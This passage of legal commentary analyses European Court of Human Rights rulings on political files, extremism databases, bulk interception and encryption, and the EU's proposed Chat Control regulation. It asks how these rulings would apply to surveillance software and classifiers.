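The applicants said that the police had used the files to watch political dissidents. The government replied that the files had not affected the applicants' freedom. It said that none of them except Ehnebom had undergone a security check, that apparently no outsider had read the information, and that they had always been free to express their opinions and join any organisation they liked.

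In § 107 the Court partly agreed. Although the applicants had given no specific information about how the files had hindered them, it held that storing data on someone's political opinions, affiliations and activities, if unjustified under Article 8, "*ipso facto* [by that very fact] constitutes an unjustified interference" with the rights in Articles 10 and 11. The Court found violations of both articles for all the applicants except Segerstedt-Wiberg.

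This rule spares applicants from having to prove that a file deterred someone. The Court did not explain the rule, but it is easy to justify, because political files can discourage political activity and a state should not take that risk without a good reason to keep the file. The main objection is that Articles 10 and 11 add little if a breach of them follows automatically from a breach of Article 8. Finding a breach of them does at least make clear that the harm extends beyond one person's privacy.

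The Court let the police withhold the rest of the applicants' files, because full disclosure could undermine secret surveillance. But it found that all five, including Segerstedt-Wiberg, lacked an effective remedy, partly because they had no direct way to get the information erased. It awarded them between 3,000 and 7,000 euros each. A Council of Europe page, *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden*, quotes Frejd's reaction: "you can't keep recording in this way".

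### Would the rule apply to software that infers political views?

If the police ran software that read public posts, scored each user's sympathy for a radical party and mapped who knew whom, the government might argue that a score was only a statistical guess and did not reveal anyone's actual opinions.

If uncertain and disputed notes count as data on political activity, as the Swedish files suggest, a score of 0.8 for party sympathy should count too. The report on Nygren was also a guess, since its author wrote only that the young man in Warsaw was "probably" him. The government cited that word as evidence of care, but still lost. The Court also did not need to know whether Schmid had really recommended violence.

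Nygren had no personal file, either. His name appeared in a general report, which the police found only after he told them where to look. Software that can search a whole archive would find every such mention in seconds. If it was unjustified to keep a mention that was so hard to find, the ease of finding it with software would make keeping it harder to defend.

Maps of networks are less straightforward. The Swedish government said that the police might register someone for being in contact with a suspect, or for being active in a circle that had attracted a foreign intelligence service. The Court noted such examples and still found the law clear enough. Software can apply rules like these on a very large scale. One document in Frejd's file named about a hundred people, and a program that linked each of them to all the others would create about 4,950 links (100 × 99 / 2) from that document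 alone. The Court examined the Swedish files person by person, so a state would presumably have to justify what it kept on each individual, and appearing on the same list as Frejd would be a weak justification.

The rule in § 107, however, applies only once the Court has found a violation of Article 8, and the age of the entries counted heavily against Sweden. If a party's members have recently attacked somebody, the police may well have good reason to keep a score that their software has just calculated.

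The Court also referred only to *storing* data. If a program scores a million people and keeps only the hundred highest scores, the police have assessed everyone's politics but stored almost nothing about most of them. Those people might still have a complaint under Article 8, which covers other uses of personal data, if they found out that the police had scored them. But the Court would have to extend § 107 to treat a breach of Article 8 as automatically a breach of Article 11.

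### Catt: a peaceful protester in an extremism database

John Catt had been active in the British peace movement since 1948. From 2005 he attended demonstrations by Smash EDO, a group that wanted to close an arms company's factory in Brighton. Some of its protests involved serious disorder. The police twice arrested Catt for obstructing the road, but he had no convictions.

In 2010, when he was about 85, Catt asked the police what information they held on him. They disclosed 66 entries from a national "Extremism database", mostly in records about other people. Thirteen entries concerned demonstrations elsewhere, including at a trade union congress and a Labour Party conference. The entries typically gave his name, address and date of birth, and noted that he had been present. The police refused to delete them and gave no reasons. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the police by four votes to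 one, partly because it considered the intrusion minor, given that Catt had protested openly and wanted to be noticed.

In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It accepted that the police could collect the data, because Catt had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent group and because officers often cannot tell at first which information will be useful. But it found no pressing need to keep the data. The rules set no maximum period for keeping it, and scheduled reviews had not led the police to delete any of it. The government also found four more records on Catt after the British courts had ruled, and the police could not explain why they had not disclosed them earlier.

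The political content made this worse. The police defined domestic extremism as criminal action "outside the democratic process", but a union congress is plainly part of that process. The Court concluded that keeping the data "must have had a 'chilling effect'". This is stronger than its later remark in Glukhin that facial recognition could have one, although here too the Court did not identify anyone who had been deterred from taking part.

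In *Catt*, the Court ruled only on Article 8, and cited Article 11's special protection of peaceful protest and trade unions to explain why the lack of safeguards was so serious. Under the reasoning in *Segerstedt-Wiberg*, the same facts would also have breached Articles 10 and 11, because the police had stored political data without justification. A future protester in Catt's position should therefore also rely on those articles.

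### What Catt means for newer technology

The British government argued that finding and deleting all the entries would be too much work because the database was not fully automated. The Court was not convinced, and added that it would be "entirely contrary to the need to protect private life" if a government could build a database that was difficult to edit and then use this as an excuse for not deleting anything. Police might face the same objection if they trained a classifier on data they should have deleted. Removing a protester's posts from the training set would not remove their effect on the trained model, but that difficulty would result from how the police chose to build the system.

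The government had asked the Court to defer to the British judges. The Court declined, recalling that close scrutiny is important when a state's powers are obscure, "especially where the technology available is continually becoming more sophisticated". It took this idea from cases on covert surveillance, although the police had watched Catt openly. The remark supports strict review but does not condemn any particular tool. Privacy International, which intervened in the case, had warned that treating openly collected information as harmless would allow mass monitoring through social media, facial recognition and body-worn cameras. The Court did not discuss those examples.

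Lady Hale, one of the British judges, had voted for the police, but thought that a single record bringing together everything about Catt would be more objectionable because it might deter people from protesting. She would have been inclined to find such a record unjustified. Her distinction made sense for paper files, but searching a database for a name immediately produces much the same dossier.

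Two of the seven Strasbourg judges, Pauliine Koskelo and Gilberto Felici, would have based the ruling on the quality of the law. They argued that a rule against keeping unnecessary data means little if the data can be kept for something as vague as "policing purposes". The majority had similar concerns but left the question open. Their approach would help more people than the majority's, because a government can distinguish the majority's ruling by pointing out that a later protester is younger than Catt or has a conviction, but that would not answer an objection to the law itself.

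### "Extremist" labels and the lists that follow

British police used at least three working definitions of "domestic extremism", and in Russia a similarly vague label can lead to prison. *Anti-Corruption Foundation (FBK) and Others v. Russia* (2025), which became final in March 2026, concerned Alexei Navalny's organisations. On 30 April 2021 Russia's financial monitoring service put his network of regional offices on a list of organisations involved in "terrorism and extremism". A Moscow court declared the network extremist only on 9 June, forty days later.

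The label soon affected individuals too. Some of Navalny's associates were put on a list of people "involved" in an extremist organisation, which automatically barred them from standing for election for three to five years. According to the applicants, by July 2024 the authorities had opened criminal cases against more than 50 people for alleged involvement and prosecuted at least 37 for donating, and courts had convicted at least 57 for displaying banned symbols, including photographs of Navalny.

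The Court found a violation of Article 11, read in the light of Article 10. The Russian definition of extremism was so broad that nobody could have foreseen that peaceful political work would lead to an organisation's dissolution. The Moscow court had not identified any statement that incited violence or hatred. The Strasbourg Court also found that Russia's real purpose had been to eliminate the organised opposition around Navalny.

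The ruling was about the label, and the Court did not have to consider software. But automated checks depend on lists like these. A program that compares bank customers or election candidates with an official list may match every name correctly and still be unjust, because the list should never have existed. Donors are especially exposed because software can easily search bank transfers.

A label can also lead to more surveillance. Strasbourg Observers' *The importance of judicial diction in the face of autocratisation* (2026) explains that organisations labelled "foreign agents" generally face heavy reporting duties and closer state monitoring. Russia gave Navalny's foundation that label because it had received the equivalent of 1,944 euros from abroad.

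The Court has also objected to vague ideas of membership. In *Selishcheva and Others v. Russia* (2025), it criticised election bans for "involvement" in extremist organisations, because the authorities had applied the word to lawful activities without proof of extremism. Software that maps networks estimates how closely a person is connected to a group, which is quite similar to "involvement".

Turkish courts went further and treated having an app as proof of membership of a banned organisation. Rogalska Hedlund (2026), in *Europadomstolens domar*, describes judgments from December 2025 about 2,420 people convicted of terrorism solely because they had a particular mobile app. The Court again found the convictions arbitrary and without a basis in law. In the leading case, Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023), the Grand Chamber also found a violation of Article 11, because the Turkish courts had used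 a teacher's membership of a lawful trade union and a lawful association as evidence against him. The app cases rest mainly on the ban on punishment without law, but they also suggest a sensible limit for political scoring. A digital trace may give the police a reason to investigate someone, but it does not prove membership of a banned organisation.

The Court can no longer stop this practice in Russia. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2025) reports that the Russian Supreme Court labelled Navalny's foundation "terrorist" in a closed hearing in November 2025.

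### Can people assemble online?

If a thousand people joined a video call to protest against the closure of a school, the call could qualify as an assembly. They would have a common purpose and be present at the same time. The Court has deliberately left "assembly" undefined to avoid interpreting the right too narrowly, and it does not let national law decide what counts. But the examples in the 2023 guide's chapter on the scope of the right are all physical gatherings, from a walkabout protest to a session of parliament, so a lawyer would have to argue from general principles that the call qualifies.

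The Council of Europe's guidance for internet users supports the wider view. Its explanatory memorandum, *Assembly, Association and Participation*, says that people have a right to assemble and associate using the internet, such as by signing a petition. A separate Council of Europe text says that the Convention applies online as well as offline.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is more explicit. Its *General comment No. 37* (2020) says that the right of peaceful assembly in Article 21 applies to assemblies "outdoors, indoors and online". The right also covers activities that make an assembly possible, such as planning it, publicising it and communicating with other participants. A post inviting people to a march therefore falls under the Covenant's right of assembly, while the Strasbourg Court examines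 it under Article 10 of the European Convention.

The difference would matter most to people who attend without speaking. If the authorities fined everyone on the video call, those who had only listened could invoke their Article 10 right to receive information, but Article 11 better describes what they were doing. Article 11 also obliges states to protect assemblies, especially those of minorities and people with unpopular views. The organisers could cite this duty if opponents flooded the call with threats and the police did nothing.

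An online group might also be an association. The Navalny network had no legal personality, but the Court accepted it as an applicant because it was a structured network with recognised leaders and common political aims. A Facebook group with moderators, regular meetings and a campaign could make a similar argument, unlike strangers who only follow the same hashtag.

If a platform removes the group's page on its own initiative, the members face the same obstacles under Appleby as an individual user would. The UN Committee expects more of states in its general comment, which does not bind the Strasbourg Court. It says states should ensure that intermediaries "do not unduly restrict assemblies". Even so, it cites Appleby when discussing private property and asks, among other things, whether participants have other reasonable means of achieving their purpose.

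### Police monitoring of social media

The Russian police found Glukhin's pictures while monitoring the internet, but the Court ruled only on how the police had identified and pursued him, not on whether they could monitor Telegram generally.

The UN Human Rights Committee is again more specific, saying that monitoring social media for information about who takes part in peaceful assemblies may infringe privacy, even though the assemblies are public. It wants independent and transparent oversight of any decision to collect, share or keep such data.

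The Swedish and British cases give protesters a reasonable argument for the same result under the Convention. Nygren's political meeting and Catt's demonstrations were hardly private, but the police still needed a good reason to keep records of them. A protester who can show that the police have kept his or her posts about a march could therefore complain under Article 8 and use § 107 to add Articles 10 and 11. An officer who reads a public page and writes nothing down is much harder to challenge. Software that scans millions of pages is somewhere in between, and how easily it can be challenged depends largely on what it keeps.

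### Spyware against parties and NGOs

Spyware gives its operator access to a phone's messages and contacts, and often to its microphone. If the phone belongs to the treasurer of a political party, the operator may obtain the names of the party's donors.

NGO staff won cases about secret surveillance in Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary (2016) and Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland (2024). In both, the Court found that national surveillance laws violated Article 8 because they lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. The applicants did not have to prove that anyone had spied on them. The Court did not decide in either case whether hacking an organisation's phones violates its freedom of association.

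The reasoning in *Segerstedt-Wiberg* should help if the operator stores political data without justification. An NGO could add that the harm extends beyond the phone's owner, because members may leave and sources may stop calling once they learn that the authorities have read the contact list.

In the FBK case, investigators carried out about 191 searches, and police took phones and computers from Navalny's organisations, their staff and their supporters. The court orders followed a template, allowed officers to take any devices "relevant to the criminal case" and contained no facts about the individuals concerned. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 8, noting that such broad orders could have applied to virtually anyone who had ever helped the foundation. A spyware warrant that named only an organisation and "persons affiliated with" it would have the same defect, and the people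 affected would have no physical search to alert them.

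## Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom: automated searches of private messages

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, copied everything that passed along certain fibre-optic cables, and its computers searched the copies for messages that might interest an analyst. Campaign groups, a newsgathering organisation and a journalist complained about this in three cases, which the European Court of Human Rights decided together in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021).

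According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the Grand Chamber held unanimously that the British rules on bulk interception violated Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence. It also found a violation of Article 10, because the rules did not protect journalists' confidential material well enough. It made no finding about freedom of assembly or association.

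The Court examined the law as it stood in November 2017. Voorhoof (2021) notes that Britain has since updated its rules under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

### From the cable to the intelligence report

The Court described bulk interception as a four-stage process that intrudes further into private life at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the Court requires |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The agency copies the traffic on chosen cables and keeps it briefly | A body independent of the government approves the operation beforehand, knowing its purpose and the likely cables or routes |
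| Automated selection | Computers search the traffic for selectors and more complex patterns | The approval covers at least the categories of selectors; before the agency uses a selector tied to an identifiable person, someone inside it separately checks the reasons |
| Examination | An analyst opens the selected messages | The law sets out how the agency selects, examines and uses material |
| Retention and sharing | The agency keeps material, writes reports and passes some of it on | The law limits storage and requires deletion; foreign recipients must store the material securely and restrict who else sees it |

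At each stage, the agency must assess whether what it is doing is necessary and proportionate, and keep detailed records. An independent authority must supervise the whole process. Afterwards, anyone who suspects that the agency intercepted their messages must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop and to destroy the material. Neither this body nor the one that approves the operation has to be a court.

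In § 361 the Court listed eight things that national law must define clearly:

- the grounds for bulk interception;
- the circumstances in which the agency may intercept someone's communications;
- the procedure for authorisation;
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
- the precautions for sharing it;
- the limits on how long interception and storage last, and the rules on deletion;
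- supervision by an independent authority, and its powers if the agency breaks the rules;
- independent review afterwards, and the reviewing body's powers.

The Court makes a "global assessment" of the safeguards, so a state can partly make up for a weakness in one with strength in another. For example, Britain's grounds for interception were fairly broad, but the Court was willing to accept that if the other safeguards were good enough.

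A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, and the applications did not specify the categories of selectors. An analyst who wanted to search for a particular person's email address had to justify this in writing, by choosing text from a drop-down menu and adding an explanation, but nobody else had to check the justification before the search. The Court thought well of the independent commissioner who inspected these records and the tribunal that heard complaints, but held that they could not compensate for the missing checks at the start.

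The British government argued that the only meaningful interference came when the agency selected a message for examination. The Court applied Article 8 from the moment of collection, although it accepted that collecting messages and immediately discarding some of them was not a particularly serious intrusion. The Court also stopped treating access to the data as a separate interference, as the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out, and now treats it as a later and more serious part of a single process.

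The Court required the same safeguards for communications data, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. France and the Netherlands had argued that these data are less sensitive than the messages. The Court replied that an agency with enough of them can map people's social networks and track their movements. Such a map may harm a political group more than the messages would, because it can show who the members are. GCHQ kept communications data for up to several months, even when they matched no search. It may have run thousands of searches a week on people in the United Kingdom.

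### When software does the analyst's work

In the second stage the Court described, computers run a search using selectors and queries, and a person then reads the results. A language model at this stage could read every message on a cable, assess whether each writer sympathised with a banned organisation, and summarise the suspicious conversations before an analyst opened any of them.

A government could argue that this is still automated selection and needs only the second-stage safeguards. The judgment gives this argument some support, because the Court associated the later stages with human analysts. The Court also said, without apparent concern, that the initial searching was mostly automated.

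But the Court's explanation of why the intrusion grows supports the opposite conclusion. In § 330 it said that the need for safeguards is highest where "information about a particular person will be analysed" or an analyst examines the content of messages, and the first of these situations does not mention a human being. The Court also repeated that automatic processing of personal data makes safeguards more important, and that storing data in a form only a computer can read is still an interference. A program that evaluates what somebody wrote does third-stage work for everyone whose messages pass through the cable, whereas analysts have time for only a small selection.

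Some of the safeguards would need adapting for trained classifiers. The approving body has to know the categories of selectors, but a classifier has no list of search terms to categorise. To make an equivalent assessment, the body would have to know what the classifier was trained to detect, what examples it was trained on and how often it was wrong. As with filters for unlawful posts, even a low error rate could mean that most of the people it flagged were innocent.

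GCHQ also had a rule that an analyst must view a message before an intelligence report could be based on it. That rule would protect people much less if a model drafted the reports and the analyst read only a summary of the messages. An agency could preserve this protection by requiring the analyst to read the original conversation, although this would reduce the time saved by the software.

All this is an inference from the judgment. Access Now, a digital rights group that intervened in the case, told the Court that machine learning had made large collections of data more invasive, but the Court does not mention machine learning in its account of the four stages. Its later ruling in Glukhin dealt with machine analysis of faces. Podchasov v. Russia and Škoberne v. Slovenia, both decided in February 2024, concerned the retention of communications or data about them, as Voorhoof explains. The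 Court did not resolve the question of software that interprets private messages in any of these three cases.

### Searches that reach journalists' sources

If a civil servant leaks a document to a reporter, GCHQ could find their messages by searching for the reporter's email address or for the document's title, which hardly anyone else is discussing. It could also come across the reporter's communications while looking for a terrorism suspect who has phoned the reporter.

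The Court requires a judge or another independent and impartial body to approve a search beforehand if the agency knows that the selectors are connected to a journalist, or if they would make it "highly probable" that an analyst will see confidential journalistic material. That body must decide whether an overriding public interest justifies the search and whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. The Court compared such a search to a police search of a journalist's home or office, which it regards as more drastic than an order to name a source. Approval inside the agency is sufficient for a search using anyone else's email address.

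Nobody could have given this kind of approval beforehand in the third example, because the agency did not know that the suspect would call a reporter. Once it becomes apparent that the material includes confidential journalistic communications, the agency needs the same independent approval to keep storing and examining them.

British law had neither rule. An agency that deliberately sought journalistic material only had to document its reasons, and it had to give "particular consideration" to material it found by accident. The Court accepted the British rules on storing, passing on and destroying such material, but found that the system as a whole violated Article 10.

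The Court found a second violation in the rules on obtaining communications data from telephone and internet companies. An authority normally had to apply to a judge if it wanted a journalist's call records to identify a source, but not if it wanted them for some other reason, even though the records could reveal the source in either case.

The "highly probable" test should work well for newer software. A classifier trained to recognise leaks of government documents would very likely pick out conversations between reporters and their sources, even if no journalist's name appeared in the program. On the Court's reasoning, an agency would need independent approval before using it.

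The ruling protects journalists only. Human rights groups had also complained under Article 10 that the surveillance affected their work as NGOs, but the Court did not consider this complaint because they had raised it too late in the British proceedings. ARTICLE 19, an intervener, had asked the Court to give NGOs the same protection as journalists. A good argument for this is that a group that documents police violence also depends on people who will talk only in confidence.

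### Complaining without proof: the Zakharov test

People can rarely prove that an agency has secretly searched their messages, so requiring proof would make the best-hidden programs the hardest to challenge. In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), a case about the interception of mobile phone calls, the Grand Chamber set out when someone can complain about a surveillance law without showing that the authorities have used it against them.

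The Court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because the applicant belongs to a group that the law targets or because the law covers everyone who uses a particular service. It then asks whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective way to challenge it in that country. If they don't, the mere existence of the law counts as an interference. If they do, they must show that their own situation puts them potentially at risk of surveillance.

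Zakharov did not have to show that anyone had listened to his calls, because Russia had no effective remedy. In Big Brother Watch, some of the applicants complained that GCHQ could ask the American National Security Agency for intercepted messages. Because Britain had an effective remedy, they had to show that they were at risk. They could do so because the British tribunal had confirmed that GCHQ had kept messages belonging to at least two of the human rights groups.

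The test is fair to both sides. Applicants from countries with good remedies have to show more in Strasbourg, but they can take their suspicions to a national tribunal first. Applicants also avoid the difficulty of proof that Glukhin faced, because their complaint is about the law itself.

Zakharov was decided under Article 8. In Big Brother Watch the Court extended the result to Article 10 for the journalists. It reasoned that a system that interfered with their private life also interfered with their freedom of expression as journalists. It has not said the same for ordinary users. A party member who feared that an agency was searching the party's emails could use Zakharov under Article 8, but would have to argue for applying it under Article 11. Segerstedt-Wiberg would help if the agency had stored information about the member's politics.

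### Did the majority accept bulk interception too readily?

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Britain had violated Articles 8 and 10, but he rejected the core of the majority's reasoning. He thought the British government's case amounted to "trust us". He complained that the government had not told the Court how many selectors GCHQ used or how many cables it tapped, and that the Court had not insisted on finding out.

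He counted 23 European states that explicitly or implicitly prohibited untargeted bulk interception, and only seven Council of Europe members that practised it. If there was a European consensus, he wrote, it was against the practice. He would have allowed an agency to search only for a particular person's communications, on reasonable suspicion and with a judge's approval. He thought a society that treated everybody as a potential suspect would be closer to a police state than to a democracy.

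Judges Paul Lemmens, Faris Vehabović and Marko Bošnjak made some of the same criticisms more mildly in a joint opinion. They regarded collection as a serious intrusion in itself, because people who know that an agency may have their messages might become a little less willing to speak, dissent or associate, though they accepted that they could not say this had already happened on a large scale. They also criticised the global assessment, because a safeguard is not a minimum if something else can make up for its absence.

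The majority justified bulk interception by pointing to the threats that states face, including terrorism, cyberattacks and the sexual exploitation of children. The people behind these threats often communicate across borders with technology that hides what they are doing, and a message's route across the internet is hard to predict. Bulk interception lets an agency find people it does not yet know about. A rule requiring reasonable suspicion would defeat that purpose, because the agency would have to name its suspects before it had found them. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation concluded, after studying a great deal of secret material, that no alternative could replace bulk interception.

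The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had concluded in 2015, citing independent American reviews, that mass surveillance did not appear to have helped prevent terrorist attacks. This and the more favourable conclusion about the British programme could both be right, since they concerned different countries' programmes, but the Court could not test the British conclusion because it had not seen the secret material. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's complaint about the evidence is therefore hard to answer.

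The majority's argument is persuasive for unknown threats but much weaker when an agency searches for the email address of somebody it has already identified. By then the agency knows whom it wants to investigate and presumably why, so it could explain this to a judge. The three judges wanted prior judicial control at this point, and they doubted that an official could assess a colleague's request impartially. They also pointed out that courts often examine an ordinary phone tap later, when the prosecution relies on it at trial, but do not normally examine the results of bulk interception.

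The Court was more divided over intelligence from abroad. It held by twelve votes to five that the British rules on requesting intercepted messages from foreign agencies did not violate Article 8.

### Podchasov v. Russia: keys that Telegram did not have

An agency that copies an encrypted message can't read it without the key. In July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt the messages of users suspected of terrorism. The order listed six phone numbers and gave Telegram a week to send the information to an FSB email address.

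Telegram refused. The six people had used its "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted. The sender's phone scrambles a message with the recipient's public key, and only a private key on the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Telegram carries the scrambled text but never has the private key, so it had nothing to send. A Moscow court fined the company and another ordered the app blocked, but it was still working in Russia when the Strasbourg Court ruled.

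Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user from Barnaul in Siberia, challenged the order with 34 other people. The Russian courts said the order did not affect their rights. He then complained to Strasbourg about the law behind the order, which also required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months and the communications data for a year. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. There was no evidence that anyone had looked at his messages, but the Zakharov test did not require any.

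His stake in an order about six other people's phones depended on how the encryption works. To read their secret chats, Telegram would have had to change its app, for example by making it send private keys to a central store. Privacy International, which intervened in the case, argued that a company could not limit such an update to particular users. Everyone would then have the weaker app, and criminals who discovered the weakness could exploit it too.

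The Court accepted this, partly because Russia had offered nothing to refute it. Another government might call an expert to testify that a company can send a modified app to just six phones. Even then, the company would have created a tool that worked on any phone, and other police forces would soon ask to use it. The Court's reasoning should still hold, but the government would have an argument that Russia did not make.

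The Court acknowledged that encryption can hinder criminal investigations. The Russian government said that terrorists had used secret chats to coordinate an attack in St Petersburg in 2017. But an intervener listed other methods of investigation, such as examining seized phones or putting an implant on a suspect's device. These take more work, which the intervener considered an advantage because it forces the police to choose their targets. The Court concluded that a duty to decrypt which risked weakening the protection of all users was disproportionate.

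The Court also said in § 76 that encryption and similar measures help people to enjoy other fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The interveners had explained that journalists and opposition activists may hesitate to contact a source or speak openly if they think somebody can read their messages. According to a UN report that the Court quoted, encryption also protects freedom of association and peaceful assembly.

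Podchasov had not complained under Article 10, so the Court's remark supports a future free speech argument but is not a holding. The Court also did not consider Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats", which do not use end-to-end encryption, because neither side had addressed how Telegram encrypts them.

Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) interprets the judgment as a message to other European governments considering backdoors in encrypted messaging services. The Court's reasons apply well beyond Russia, but the Court also condemned the FSB's direct access to all stored messages. A government that demanded only decryption, with a judge's approval each time, would try to distinguish its law on that basis.

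### The EU's plan to scan private messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that could have required services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call it Chat Control. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan from their negotiating position, but they still had to reach an agreement with the European Parliament.

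They had not done so by early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, the negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. They still disagree about whether services may look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. They also disagree about whether a judge must approve scanning and limit it to specific targets. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a negotiating round on 29 September did not settle the scanning of private chats. The next round is due on 8 December.

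In the meantime, a temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 allows services to voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. It applies until 3 April 2028.

Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the choice between two main models, one letting services voluntarily scan all their users and the other obliging them to scan users under suspicion. The second would affect far fewer people, though it sounds harsher because it is compulsory.

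The case for scanning everyone's messages is serious. When two adults exchange abuse images, neither will report the other, and the child in the pictures usually does not know about the exchange. Software that compares files with known abuse images does not need to interpret anything else in the conversation. States also have a duty to protect children. K.U. v. Finland (2008) concerned a sexual advertisement posted in a twelve-year-old boy's name. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because Finnish law gave the police no way to identify the person responsible, and it said that the confidentiality of communications must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime.

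Opponents reply that general scanning treats every user as a suspect. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament, welcomed the failure of the September talks to produce a permanent legal basis for mass scanning. The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2022 that giving public authorities general access to messages to detect grooming could affect the essence of the right to privacy. They also thought scanning might discourage services from offering strong encryption, which could have a chilling effect on free expression.

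Big Brother Watch gives governments less support for scanning private messages for child abuse images than it first appears to. The Court listed the sexual exploitation of children among the threats that states face, and it accepted that computers may search the messages of people who are not suspects, but mainly for national security and foreign intelligence. It relaxed the requirement of reasonable suspicion because bulk interception is in principle preventive and does not usually investigate a specific offence. In Britain the authorities could not use the intercepted material in a prosecution. Scanning for abuse images looks for people who have committed a crime so that the police can arrest them, which is much closer to an ordinary phone tap. This similarity favours limiting scanning to suspects and requiring a judge's approval.

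If the Court nevertheless accepted scanning of all users, the method would matter a great deal. Matching known files resembles using a selector. An independent body could approve the list of files, and a person could check each match. A grooming classifier has to interpret what people say to each other, which calls for the strongest safeguards. It could also flag a reporter interviewing a teenage survivor of abuse. That would be an accidental discovery under Big Brother Watch. If the same rule applied, nobody could continue examining the conversation without independent approval once it was clear that it was confidential journalistic material.

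Podchasov would be a major obstacle if the negotiators brought encrypted messages back into the regulation. Scanning a picture on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it technically leaves the encryption intact, and a government could use this as a defence. The Court has not ruled on that argument in the cases discussed here. But the software would examine private messages on everybody's phone to catch a small number of offenders, and anyone who gained control of the list of forbidden files could make it search for something else, such as a protest leaflet. The data protection authorities and the UN report had both criticised ways of reading messages before encryption, and the Court relied on both sources when it described the dangers of restricting encryption.

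When a service scans messages voluntarily, it is unclear whether the state is responsible. In Podchasov the Court attributed the companies' storage of messages to Russia because Russian law required it. Without such a requirement, users would probably have to argue that the state had failed to protect them from the company. Their case would be stronger if the law pressured services to scan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic, Ken Macon, who says that the governments' text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they agreed to "voluntary" scanning. If the final law does this, users could cite Google v. Russia, where the Court treated the threat of a penalty as an interference.
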